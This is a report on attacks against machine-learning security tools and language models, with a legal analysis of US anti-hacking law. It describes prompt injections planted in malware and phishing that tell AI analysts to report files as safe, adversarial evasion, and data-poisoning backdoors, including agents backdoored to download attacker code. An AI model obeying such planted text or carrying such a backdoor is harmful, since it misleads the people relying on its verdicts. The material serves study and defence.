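Here ε is a small limit on how much the input may change. CERT/CC calls ε "arbitrary", which is too strong if taken literally. A network's scores normally change smoothly with its input, so a tiny enough change to a confidently classified input will not switch the label. In practice, the change needed to switch the label is often small. The size of the change matters less for malware, because the attacker only needs the modified program to run.

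CERT/CC estimated that an attack would take anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time, and knew of no specific practical solution. The only well-tested defence was adversarial training, in which manipulated examples, correctly labelled, are added to the training data. It makes attacks considerably harder but does not guarantee protection. CERT/CC also recommended surrounding the model with other protections, especially in security products, which routinely receive hostile input.

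None of these register entries required a victim. A researcher's demonstration was enough for Cylance and Proofpoint, and VU#425163 is based on a general property of a training method. The entries are therefore an exception to the pattern of law that applies only after an incident. But a register only publishes information, so any duty on the vendor to repair the flaw has to come from other rules, as it partly does in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

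The entries also become less useful as flaws become less specific to one product. The Cylance note listed a product, a date and a patch, so a customer could check whether the update had arrived. VU#425163 lists no vendor, because CERT/CC had none to notify, and no update would fix the flaw. Whether a flaw has a CVE number also doesn't show how serious it is. The Cylance bypass never received one, although it worked on about half or more of the files in the reported tests of the unpatched product.

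### Why AI flaws are hard to patch

Musser and colleagues define a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A flaw can meet this definition without having a patch, but in practice much of vulnerability management consists of matching known flaws to installed software versions and updating the software. Musser and colleagues describe four differences between AI flaws and ordinary software flaws that make this difficult.

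Developers can often trace an ordinary software flaw to particular lines of code, but a flaw in a model comes from the interaction between its training data and the training algorithm. They may be unable to predict such a flaw before training, and they cannot test every possible input afterwards. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that in learning what good files looked like, the engine might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes. Cylance is only a partial example of such a flaw, since its staff had deliberately favoured certain programs.

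Repair may require retraining, which can be expensive or impossible and may make the model worse on normal inputs. Ashkenazy expected this problem at Cylance because the engine favoured games to avoid false alarms about them. Permeh thought retraining would be quick. The fix took three days, which supports Permeh's view, but BlackBerry's announcements gave no figures for false alarms, so it is unclear how the fix affected accuracy.

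AI flaws can also be short-lived or limited to one setting. If a developer updates a model continuously, a flaw may disappear within days and another may replace it. A company may also adapt a central model separately for many devices, so neither an attack nor a defence carries over between them. Proofpoint's scoring for each recipient has this effect. This hinders attackers, whose knowledge goes out of date, but it also makes a register entry for "version 8" of a product less informative.

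Finally, it is very unclear what counts as a flaw. Every classifier makes mistakes, and senders of lawful newsletters, like spammers, choose their words to stay out of the spam folder. A trick that hides half of all malware is plainly a security problem, but it is harder to say whether one that hides 2% is.

Because of these differences, Musser and colleagues expect developers to leave more systems in service with known flaws and to reduce the resulting risk instead of removing the cause. They do not consider the problem entirely new, since older forms of machine learning had similar weaknesses and standard risk-management methods still apply. The wording of a legal duty matters because a vendor of a neural network could comply with a rule to test against known attacks, keep a second layer of detection and monitor the results, but not with a rule to eliminate the weakness in VU#425163.

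### Text aimed at AI analysts

Security companies now also use large language models to read suspicious files and summarise what the files do. Attackers have responded with prompt injection, planting text in malware to manipulate the model that reads it. This text has no effect when the malware runs.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described an early example, which someone had uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The file contained a passage telling any AI system to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the passage on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and it failed on both. The malware looked unfinished, and its author's motive was unclear.

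Others have since used the technique in real attacks. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, counted 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco's Talos research group collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family began with a comment assuring AI tools that the script only generated prime numbers. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four actors.

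Some attackers try to stop the analysis instead of changing its verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and failed operations, apparently meant to make a model treat its session as broken and stop. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. In ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026), a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine placed a request for help with building a nuclear weapon in a comment in its script. A model trained to refuse such requests might then refuse to read the rest of the file, which helps the attacker, at least if the surrounding software treats a refusal as the absence of a finding. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times so that a model would reach its limit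 on input text before the malicious part.

The evidence that this works is mixed. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is a poor rate for a single valuable target, but adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the technique is still worthwhile for an attacker who sends out many files. The model also has to be able to read the text, so defenders can search for it, and Talos uses it as a sign of malware. SentinelLABS and ESET analysed what the attackers intended and did not report that any victim's scanner had failed.

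*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign, found by the security company Barracuda, in which attackers hid text in emails to manipulate the assistant that summarises a user's inbox. The assistant might then present a fraudulent message as legitimate or urgent. The sample email got past reputation checks by ordinary means, such as coming from a public-sector domain, so the injection was not aimed at the spam filter. The case shows that an attacker can manipulate a second AI system after the security product has let the message through. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

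Fetterman, SentinelLABS and Barracuda all advise treating the contents of a file or email as material to examine and never as instructions. This is difficult to guarantee because, as ESET points out, current language models cannot reliably tell the two apart. Like VU#425163, this weakness affects a whole type of model, and no single vendor can patch it.

In the malware cases, the four questions matter less to a prosecutor, who can usually charge the attacker over the malware itself. They matter more to the company running the scanner, which can find and date the planted text if it keeps the file and the model's output. But if the model returns a wrong verdict and nobody checks it, the company may learn of the failure only from the infection.

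### How the registers treat AI flaws now

Classification has improved since NIST filed the Proofpoint flaw under "Incorrect Comparison". The Common Weakness Enumeration, the standard list of software weakness types, has a class for prompt injection, following a submission to MITRE (2024). AVID's AI vulnerability database files both the Proofpoint and Cylance attacks as adversarial examples at the deployment stage, which describes the Proofpoint attack much better than NIST's label.

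Deciding which AI flaws should get a CVE number is harder. A working group has been developing guidance since August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a draft playbook on prompt injection and on bugs in how software loads model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications built on AI models, not in the models themselves. On that view, a malware scanner that deletes its warning whenever a model replies "safe" could have a vulnerability that its maker can fix, while the model's general tendency to follow planted text would be a weakness without a CVE number. This approach keeps the CVE list useful to people who install patches, but it leaves out much of what CERT/CC warned about in 2020.

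The programme is also short of capacity. Participants in a July 2026 meeting reported sharply higher workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports an average of 174 new entries a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, and one forecast of about 70,000 for the year. CISA wants AI companies to play a larger part, and some could be authorised to issue CVE numbers. Those companies would bring expertise the programme needs, but they might also have to decide whether failures of their own models count as vulnerabilities.

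## The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applied to both attacks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, probably covers poisoning a security product, even when the attacker does not break into any system, but probably does not cover an input that merely fools the product. Legal scholars base these conclusions on scenarios and on older cases about malware, floods of email and a faulty poker machine.

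### The access offence and the damage offence

The Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and has broadened it several times. It now protects practically any computer connected to the internet, and two of its offences matter most for attacks on AI.

The access offence, section 1030(a)(2), applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Someone acting "without authorization" is generally an outsider with no permission, while someone who "exceeds authorized access" has some permission, as an employee does, but uses it to reach information they have no right to. Reading the information is enough to "obtain" it.

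The damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), does not require access. A prosecutor has to prove four things:

- the defendant knowingly caused "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command"
- the transmission damaged a protected computer
- the defendant intended the damage
- the defendant had no authorisation to cause it

The Act defines damage as any "impairment to the integrity or availability" of information, data, a program or a system. Courts have read this broadly. In *Pulte Homes* (2011), a labour union swamped a building company with thousands of calls and emails. The appeals court held that transmissions cause damage if they reduce a company's ability to use its systems, although each email was harmless by itself. In *United States v. Yücel* (2015), a federal court in New York held that malware damages a computer if the machine no longer responds only to its owner's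 commands.

A first conviction for the damage offence carries up to ten years in prison if the attack caused one of several listed harms, and up to one year otherwise. The listed harms include losses of $5,000 within a year, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. "Loss" includes the cost of restoring a program to its earlier condition, which would seem to cover retraining a poisoned model, so an attack on a commercial detector could easily cause $5,000 in losses.

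### *Van Buren v. United States*

Before 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorised access. Kumar and colleagues counted four courts that read the phrase to cover access for an improper purpose, such as one forbidden by a website's terms of service. Three others required the person to bypass a technical barrier. Terms of service often forbid users to interfere with a service, so under the broader reading, someone who poisoned a model through an ordinary account might have committed the access offence.

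The Supreme Court adopted the narrow view in June 2021, by six votes to three. Van Buren, a police officer, was allowed to use a police database only for police work, but had searched it for information to sell. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The database was not off limits to Van Buren, so his corrupt motive did not make the search an access offence. The majority feared that the broader reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", as quoted by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. The dissenters relied on the statute's text and history and on ordinary principles of property law.

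Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the opinion cites five times, explained in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a person has to bypass a gate that is down to violate the Act. In a footnote, the Court left open whether contracts and policies can serve as gates, or only technical barriers. The EFF, a digital-rights organisation, found the footnote "a bit odd" because most of the opinion points towards technical barriers.

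Lower courts have since begun to decide what counts as a gate. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website open to everyone has no gate, even if its owner has sent a visitor a cease-and-desist letter. A trial court in Utah was stricter, holding that a jury could find unauthorised access where somebody had guessed the addresses of unprotected pages that were obviously meant to be private.

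A mailbox or a service such as VirusTotal that accepts submissions from anyone has no access restriction to bypass. The access offence still covers a poisoner who uses stolen accounts or breaks into a company's servers. Against anyone else, a prosecutor would have to rely mainly on the damage offence, which the Court was not asked to interpret.

### A model altered on its way to the user

The clearest case is an attack on the supply chain. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) imagine an attacker who intercepts and changes a ready-made model while a company downloads it over an unencrypted connection. They consider this a straightforward violation, because the attacker has accessed and altered the model without permission. Kumar and colleagues agreed in 2020, provided the attacker had got past some security barrier, and thought the damage offence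 probably applied as well. After *Van Buren*, a defence lawyer might argue that an unencrypted connection has no gate. But changing a model's parameters clearly impairs its integrity, so the damage offence should apply anyway.

An attacker could also train a model with a backdoor and post it on a public site for sharing models. The attacker bypasses no security, and the victim chooses to install the model. The same is true of Trojan horses, which are harmful programs disguised as useful ones, and courts have applied the damage offence to them. In practice, it would be hard to prove that the publisher knew about the backdoor, since it might have come from someone else's model that the publisher built on.

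### Poisoned training data

Siva Kumar and colleagues discussed an experiment in which researchers poisoned a healthcare dataset, changing the recommended drug dose for a tenth of the patients by 359%. They thought such an attack could "plausibly" violate the Act, with the poisoned examples as the transmitted code and the disrupted model as the damaged system. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues went further, considering such corruption "very likely" to be damage and poisoning therefore a *prima facie* violation, meaning that the facts would establish the offence unless the defence rebutted them.

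That reading fits the words of the statute well. An emailed message or uploaded file is "information", so a prosecutor doesn't have to argue that it is "code". Damage is harder to show, because in the earlier "invoice" example nobody falsified the training data and only the filter got worse. But the definition of damage covers programs and systems as well as data, and *Pulte Homes* shows that individually harmless messages can cause damage in bulk. A backdoor also fits the reasoning in *Yücel*, since the model responds to a trigger that only the attacker knows.

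The statute requires only that the damage result from the transmission. The defendant might answer that the developer's own training run changed the parameters, but this is a weak defence because a virus also does its harm when the victim's computer runs it.

Intent could be harder to prove, but it would not have been much of an obstacle in the 2013 attack on Microsoft, because the crafted files had no obvious innocent purpose outside research. The errors also affected far more than the ten computers needed for the longer sentence. If anyone had identified the culprit, the damage offence would have been a strong charge. The Act also punishes attempts, so the spammers who tried to skew Gmail's filter would not escape liability just because Google's safeguards worked. The rule on attempts also matters when investigators find a backdoor before anyone uses it.

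### Systems that invite feedback

The case is weaker when the owner has asked the public to shape the system. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016, was trained on its conversations with the public. Users exploited this, Tay began to post racist comments, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Kumar and colleagues call this the "canonical example" of poisoning through feedback and do not exempt it from their finding on damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues were more doubtful in the 2018 paper, which has two of the same authors. They asked when innocuous inputs become malicious, and when a system with such an open-ended purpose has become damaged. Microsoft described a coordinated attack but also admitted a "critical oversight" in its preparations.

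In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) make a similar point with an invented lender. The lender asks internet users to submit examples of behaviour and rate how risky each one is, then trains a credit-scoring model on the answers. A group of teenagers submits thousands of pictures of skateboarders rated "risk averse". One of the teenagers, whose social-media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers could be seen as planting a Trojan horse or as following the lender's badly chosen rules.

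Calo and colleagues cite *United States v. Kane* for the second view. In that case, a gambler discovered that pressing buttons in a certain order made an electronic poker machine pay out. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the Act because the gambler had not circumvented any security. *Kane* is unpublished, so it has little force as a precedent. The damage offence also does not require circumventing security. The poker machine worked as before once the gambler had left, so the case is a better analogy for evasion than for poisoning.

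A spam filter is somewhere between Tay and a closed system. Its owner invites users to vote on messages, but for the specific purpose of identifying spam, and most messages can be correctly classified as spam or not. A court could therefore tell whether false votes had made the filter worse more easily than it could decide what Tay should have learned.

### Evasive inputs

The early papers did not settle whether the Act covers evasion. Calo and colleagues imagine the founder of a driverless-car company who defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that its cars read them as speed-limit signs, and someone gets hurt. A prosecutor could argue that the sign transmits "information" to the car and endangers the public. The defence could argue that changing the visible world is not a transmission comparable to a flood of internet traffic, and that the car's detector is undamaged. Siva Kumar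 and colleagues leaned towards the prosecutor's argument. In their scenario, a doctored cheque causes a bank's image-recognition system to read a higher amount, and they suggest that the bank's financial loss could count as the damage.

That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the statute, which treats money as "loss" and defines damage separately. Kumar and colleagues reversed the conclusion in 2020 and found that evasion was unlikely to violate either provision. In the Cylance bypass, they reasoned, the input only causes the model to give a wrong answer, without destroying or corrupting anything or making the system less usable. They argued that copying a model from its answers, the technique behind the Proofpoint attack, also causes no damage. It could have been an access offence only under the broad reading that the Supreme Court later rejected.

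The 2020 reading is better because, if every wrong answer impaired a classifier's integrity, even someone who worded a newsletter carefully to get it past a filter would damage the filter. Under that reading, prosecutors can still charge an attacker with the damage offence for what the malware does once it gets through.

### Prompt injection

The text transmitted in a prompt injection is a kind of command, and legal writers disagree about whether the Act covers it. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that such manipulation can be a computer crime under the Act, but accepts that some of it may be protected speech or security research. Its concerns include users who get an AI system to write malicious code. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* examines indirect injection against AI agents, such as hidden instructions to leak credentials, process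 a $5,000 payment or delete backups. It concludes that the Act, designed with human hackers in mind, has gaps that leave these attacks uncovered.

The answer may depend on what the text makes the system do. Deleted backups are damage on any reading, and the attacker knowingly sent the command that led to it. If credentials leak, it is less clear who "accessed" the computer, because the victim's own agent opened the files. A similar question arose when Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products had no authorisation, and that Perplexity had declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon block the assistant. A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to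 Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction in August because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers".

If the person who gives an agent its task is the one who accesses the computer, a stranger who plants text for the agent to read may not have accessed it. A prosecutor could reply that Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to go to Amazon, whereas the victim of a prompt injection never wanted the agent to leak anything. The ruling also concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court assessed Amazon's likelihood of success and did not finally decide the case.

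Text that tells a malware scanner to report a file as safe is harder to classify under the Act. Like evasion, it only produces a wrong verdict. But Kumar and colleagues treated one attack on an unaltered model as damage. In this attack, called "reprogramming", special queries force a model to do a job its owner never intended, such as using a photo service's image recognition to solve CAPTCHAs. A prosecutor could argue that the planted text also reprograms the scanner, since it replaces the scanner's task. The defence would answer that the scanner works normally on the next file.

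Civil courts have also started to deal with prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from the American law firm Kilpatrick, presents a Brazilian labour court's May 2026 decision as a precedent for sanctions over the technique.

### Whether to change the statute

In 2023, Musser and colleagues advised against new laws aimed at attacks on AI. They expected any attempt to criminalise "AI hacking" to be overbroad, a problem that has troubled the Act for years, and preferred to wait for the courts. Other criminal laws also cover much of what the Act misses. Wire fraud, for instance, is broader than the Act and could cover many attacks that cost the victim money. Someone who injured bystanders by defacing a stop sign would be easy to prosecute for a form of endangerment.

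Kumar and colleagues also argue that companies have more reason to build technical protection if they cannot threaten users with prosecution for breaching terms of service. They argue that criminals ignore such terms, while researchers who read them may abandon useful tests. A company that has suffered a loss can still sue for breach of contract.

Calo and colleagues want Congress to clarify the Act, mainly to restrain prosecutors. If tricking a car with a defaced sign is hacking, they see no obvious reason why wearing make-up to confuse an airport's facial recognition is not. The Act also covers attempts, so a person who wore the make-up all day might commit an attempted offence at every camera. They also worry that if tricking a model does not count as hacking, companies may feel no legal pressure to make their models resilient. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission could treat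 poor resilience to known attacks as an unfair practice.

Neither camp wants a broad new crime, but they disagree over whether to legislate for researchers now. The Act has no exemption for security research, whereas American copyright law has one for encryption research. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar note in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* that 23 AI experts called in March 2024 for legal and technical protection for good-faith testing of AI systems.

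Security researchers already have some protection. In May 2022, the Justice Department told its lawyers to decline prosecutions over good-faith security research, and many companies run disclosure programmes that permit outsiders to test their products. *Van Buren* also reduced the risk that breaking terms of service would violate the Act. Researchers who fool their own copy of an antivirus product, as Skylight Cyber's researchers did with Cylance, now face little risk under the Act.

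Researchers who test poisoning on a live service face more legal risk, because they deliberately make someone else's model worse and the text of the damage offence makes no exception for good motives. The Justice Department's policy does not stop a company from suing them. An exemption for research would solve this problem, but it would need limits because such tests can cause harm. Kaspersky Lab's 2010 experiment with VirusTotal exposed a weakness, but it also led other companies' products to flag harmless files.

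### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has joined, requires its members to create comparable offences. Its access offence, much like the American one, depends on entry "without right". Two other offences do not require entry. Data interference (Article 4) means intentionally damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing computer data without right. System interference (Article 5) means seriously hindering the functioning of a computer system by listed methods that include inputting data.

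Altering a model in transit fits Article 4, since the model's parameters are data. Poisoning training data fits less neatly, because the attacker adds examples without changing the existing ones. A prosecutor would have to argue that the attacker altered the parameters indirectly, through the developer's training run. Article 5 suits availability poisoning, but a backdoor that affects one file in a million hardly hinders the system's functioning. The American phrase "impairment to the integrity" is probably a better fit for targeted poisoning. Evasion fits neither article. The articles set only minimum offences, and the result in any country depends on its own statute.

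### How far the attacks fall outside criminal law

US law mostly does cover attackers who poison models. Poisoning often involves no unauthorised access, but it probably counts as damage in law, and the damage offence does not require unauthorised access. Evasion usually involves neither unauthorised access nor damage, and criminal law applies through whatever the attacker does next. Prompt injection can be treated like either attack, depending on its effects.

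Enforcement is the larger obstacle. A prosecutor must identify a defendant and prove intent, and in the poisoning cases described earlier nobody established who was responsible. Both tasks are harder when the attack's effects are delayed, but the delay need not defeat a civil claim, because victims may sue within two years of discovering the damage.

The Act also does not address the fourth question, whether anyone had a duty beforehand. It punishes attackers but does not require the maker of a detector to check its training data. Nobody can sue under the Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, so a customer whose antivirus product learned from poisoned files would need to seek a remedy under another law.

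## Backdoors planted in language models with a few hundred documents

In October 2025, researchers reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, regardless of how much clean text the model was also trained on. Language models learn mostly from text that anyone can publish on the web, and some AI security systems use them to read suspicious files. A malware scanner built on a poisoned model could inherit the backdoor.

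The backdoor in the main experiment only made the models write gibberish. Experiments in 2026 came closer to a dangerous attack, but making it reliable took far more documents.

### The 250-document experiments

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, selected datasets to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

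Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, focused on pretraining. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, producing 72 models.

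Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its answers, which measures how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

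The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times higher for the smaller model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They resumed the training of an existing model, Pythia, and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. The poisoned share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5% between runs, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned the post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1 so that it would obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. That backdoor is more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, but the attacker would have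 to get poisoned examples into the post-training data, for instance by infiltrating a contractor that writes it.

### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

Earlier studies of pretraining had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. On this assumption, models become harder to poison as their training sets grow. If the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, larger training sets are easier to poison, because they draw on more places where the attacker can publish. In the notation used earlier, the attack's success depends on the size of P and hardly at all on the size of D.

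In the simple spam filter described earlier, by contrast, the attack's effect depends on the amount of clean data. The attacker's 300 spam messages raised the score of "meeting" from 5% to 54%, but the filter had only 1,000 other spam messages. With 100,000, the score would have risen to only about 6%, because the filter would have had much more clean evidence about the same word. Hardly any clean documents contain a rare trigger, so nearly everything a language model learns about it comes from the attacker. This is probably part of the reason for the difference. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

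Clean data has more effect if it comes after the poisoned data. When the researchers kept training the German-switching models on clean text alone, the backdoors slowly weakened. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and their largest model was small compared with today's leading systems.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot. It could be more serious in a malware scanner, since an attacker who put the trigger in a malicious file might stop the scanner from giving a usable verdict. But the attacker would first have to get the poisoned documents into the training set, whereas Souly and colleagues added them directly.

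### Getting text into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the attack mentioned earlier, in which someone buys web domains listed in a dataset and replaces their content. The paper examines ten datasets of image addresses with captions or names. For $60 a year, an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images.

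To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of trials. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen image as sexually explicit in over 90% of trials.

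Text from Wikipedia is open to a different attack. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, and the snapshot will keep the edit even after volunteers remove it from the live site, which they usually do within minutes.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia randomise the order in which it snapshots articles, or delay new edits until moderators have checked them. For image datasets, they proposed that maintainers publish a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the ten maintainers adopted this, but three large datasets released after the researchers first published their findings had no hashes. Checking hashes also excludes images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes them. About 175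 million images in LAION-400M had changed within five months of its release, so a strict check would have discarded over 40% of the dataset.

Language models learn mainly from general web pages, many of them from Common Crawl, a public archive. In Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, the attacker posts comments on other people's websites. The researchers examined 181,857 archived pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poisoned text and ran the pages through an openly published process for preparing training data. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore:

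0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Most pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,500 comments, which an automated spammer could easily do.

These figures come from a simulation. Real websites may block automated comments, and AI companies may use stricter filters. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used, but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

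### False medical claims

An attacker who only wants a model to repeat something false does not need a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. According to the paper's supplement, they used an OpenAI model to write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100, and trained models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters.

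Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made the models more likely to produce harmful medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, puts the increase at 4.8%. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital choosing a model by those scores would have had no warning. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where the study's lead neurosurgeon works, the team also showed how to hide false articles in invisible code on web pages. A crawler could collect this text without visitors seeing it.

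It is unclear whether a fixed number of documents would be enough here too. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that a similar attack on a model with 70 billion parameters would take 40,000 articles and still cost under $100. That estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, rather than the number of poisoned documents. The assumption is reasonable for medicine, since accurate text about a common drug is plentiful and would dilute false claims about it.

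Graf and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of poisoned text may matter for planting claims as well. They trained models to prefer one company to another, such as Citroën to Renault. A model with 65 million parameters had about 260,000 poisoned tokens in its pretraining data, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters had about 280,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, despite having 11 times as much clean text. But the web probably contains fewer comparisons of Citroën with Renault than articles about a common drug, so this is weak evidence about medicine.

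Alber and colleagues' defence checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, although nearly a fifth of its warnings were false alarms. The check works whatever caused the model's error, but it needs a reliable record of what is true, which malware analysts do not have for a file that nobody has seen before.

### Backdoors that survive later training

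Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a much more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so they would not have to decide in advance what harm to do.

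The researchers compared two kinds of poison: sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command, and ordinary-looking technical documents that stated as fact that the trigger called for that command. The technical documents are harder to filter out and worked much better. With the more effective of two triggers, they succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 3.2% for the sample conversations. A prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

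That trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on the company's own computers. The other trigger, which succeeded on 10.5% of prompts, was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. Without a trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests.

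A backdoor can survive post-training, but the 92.7% result took about 500,000 poisoned documents. With the rare string as the trigger, Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' main result. The finished agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a model that has only been pretrained, but nobody in these studies gained reliable control of a finished agent with so few.

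Larger models might need less poison. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. But Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for biased preferences. Post-training left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. This may be because a fixed command is more durable than a biased preference. Both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading ones, and Hu and colleagues regard the effect of scale as the most important open question.

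### Scanning a model for backdoors

A company that builds a security product on somebody else's model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it would have to look for backdoors in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. The scanner relies on three properties of poisoned models:

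- They tend to memorise the poison. If the scanner prompts them with the special markers that structure a chat, they often reproduce pieces of it, including the trigger.
- They process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable when it appears.
- They often respond to an incomplete or garbled trigger, so the scanner does not have to find the exact one.

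The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

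This is a good result for a method that requires no extra training, but Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a "silver bullet". The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only reach the model over the internet cannot use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

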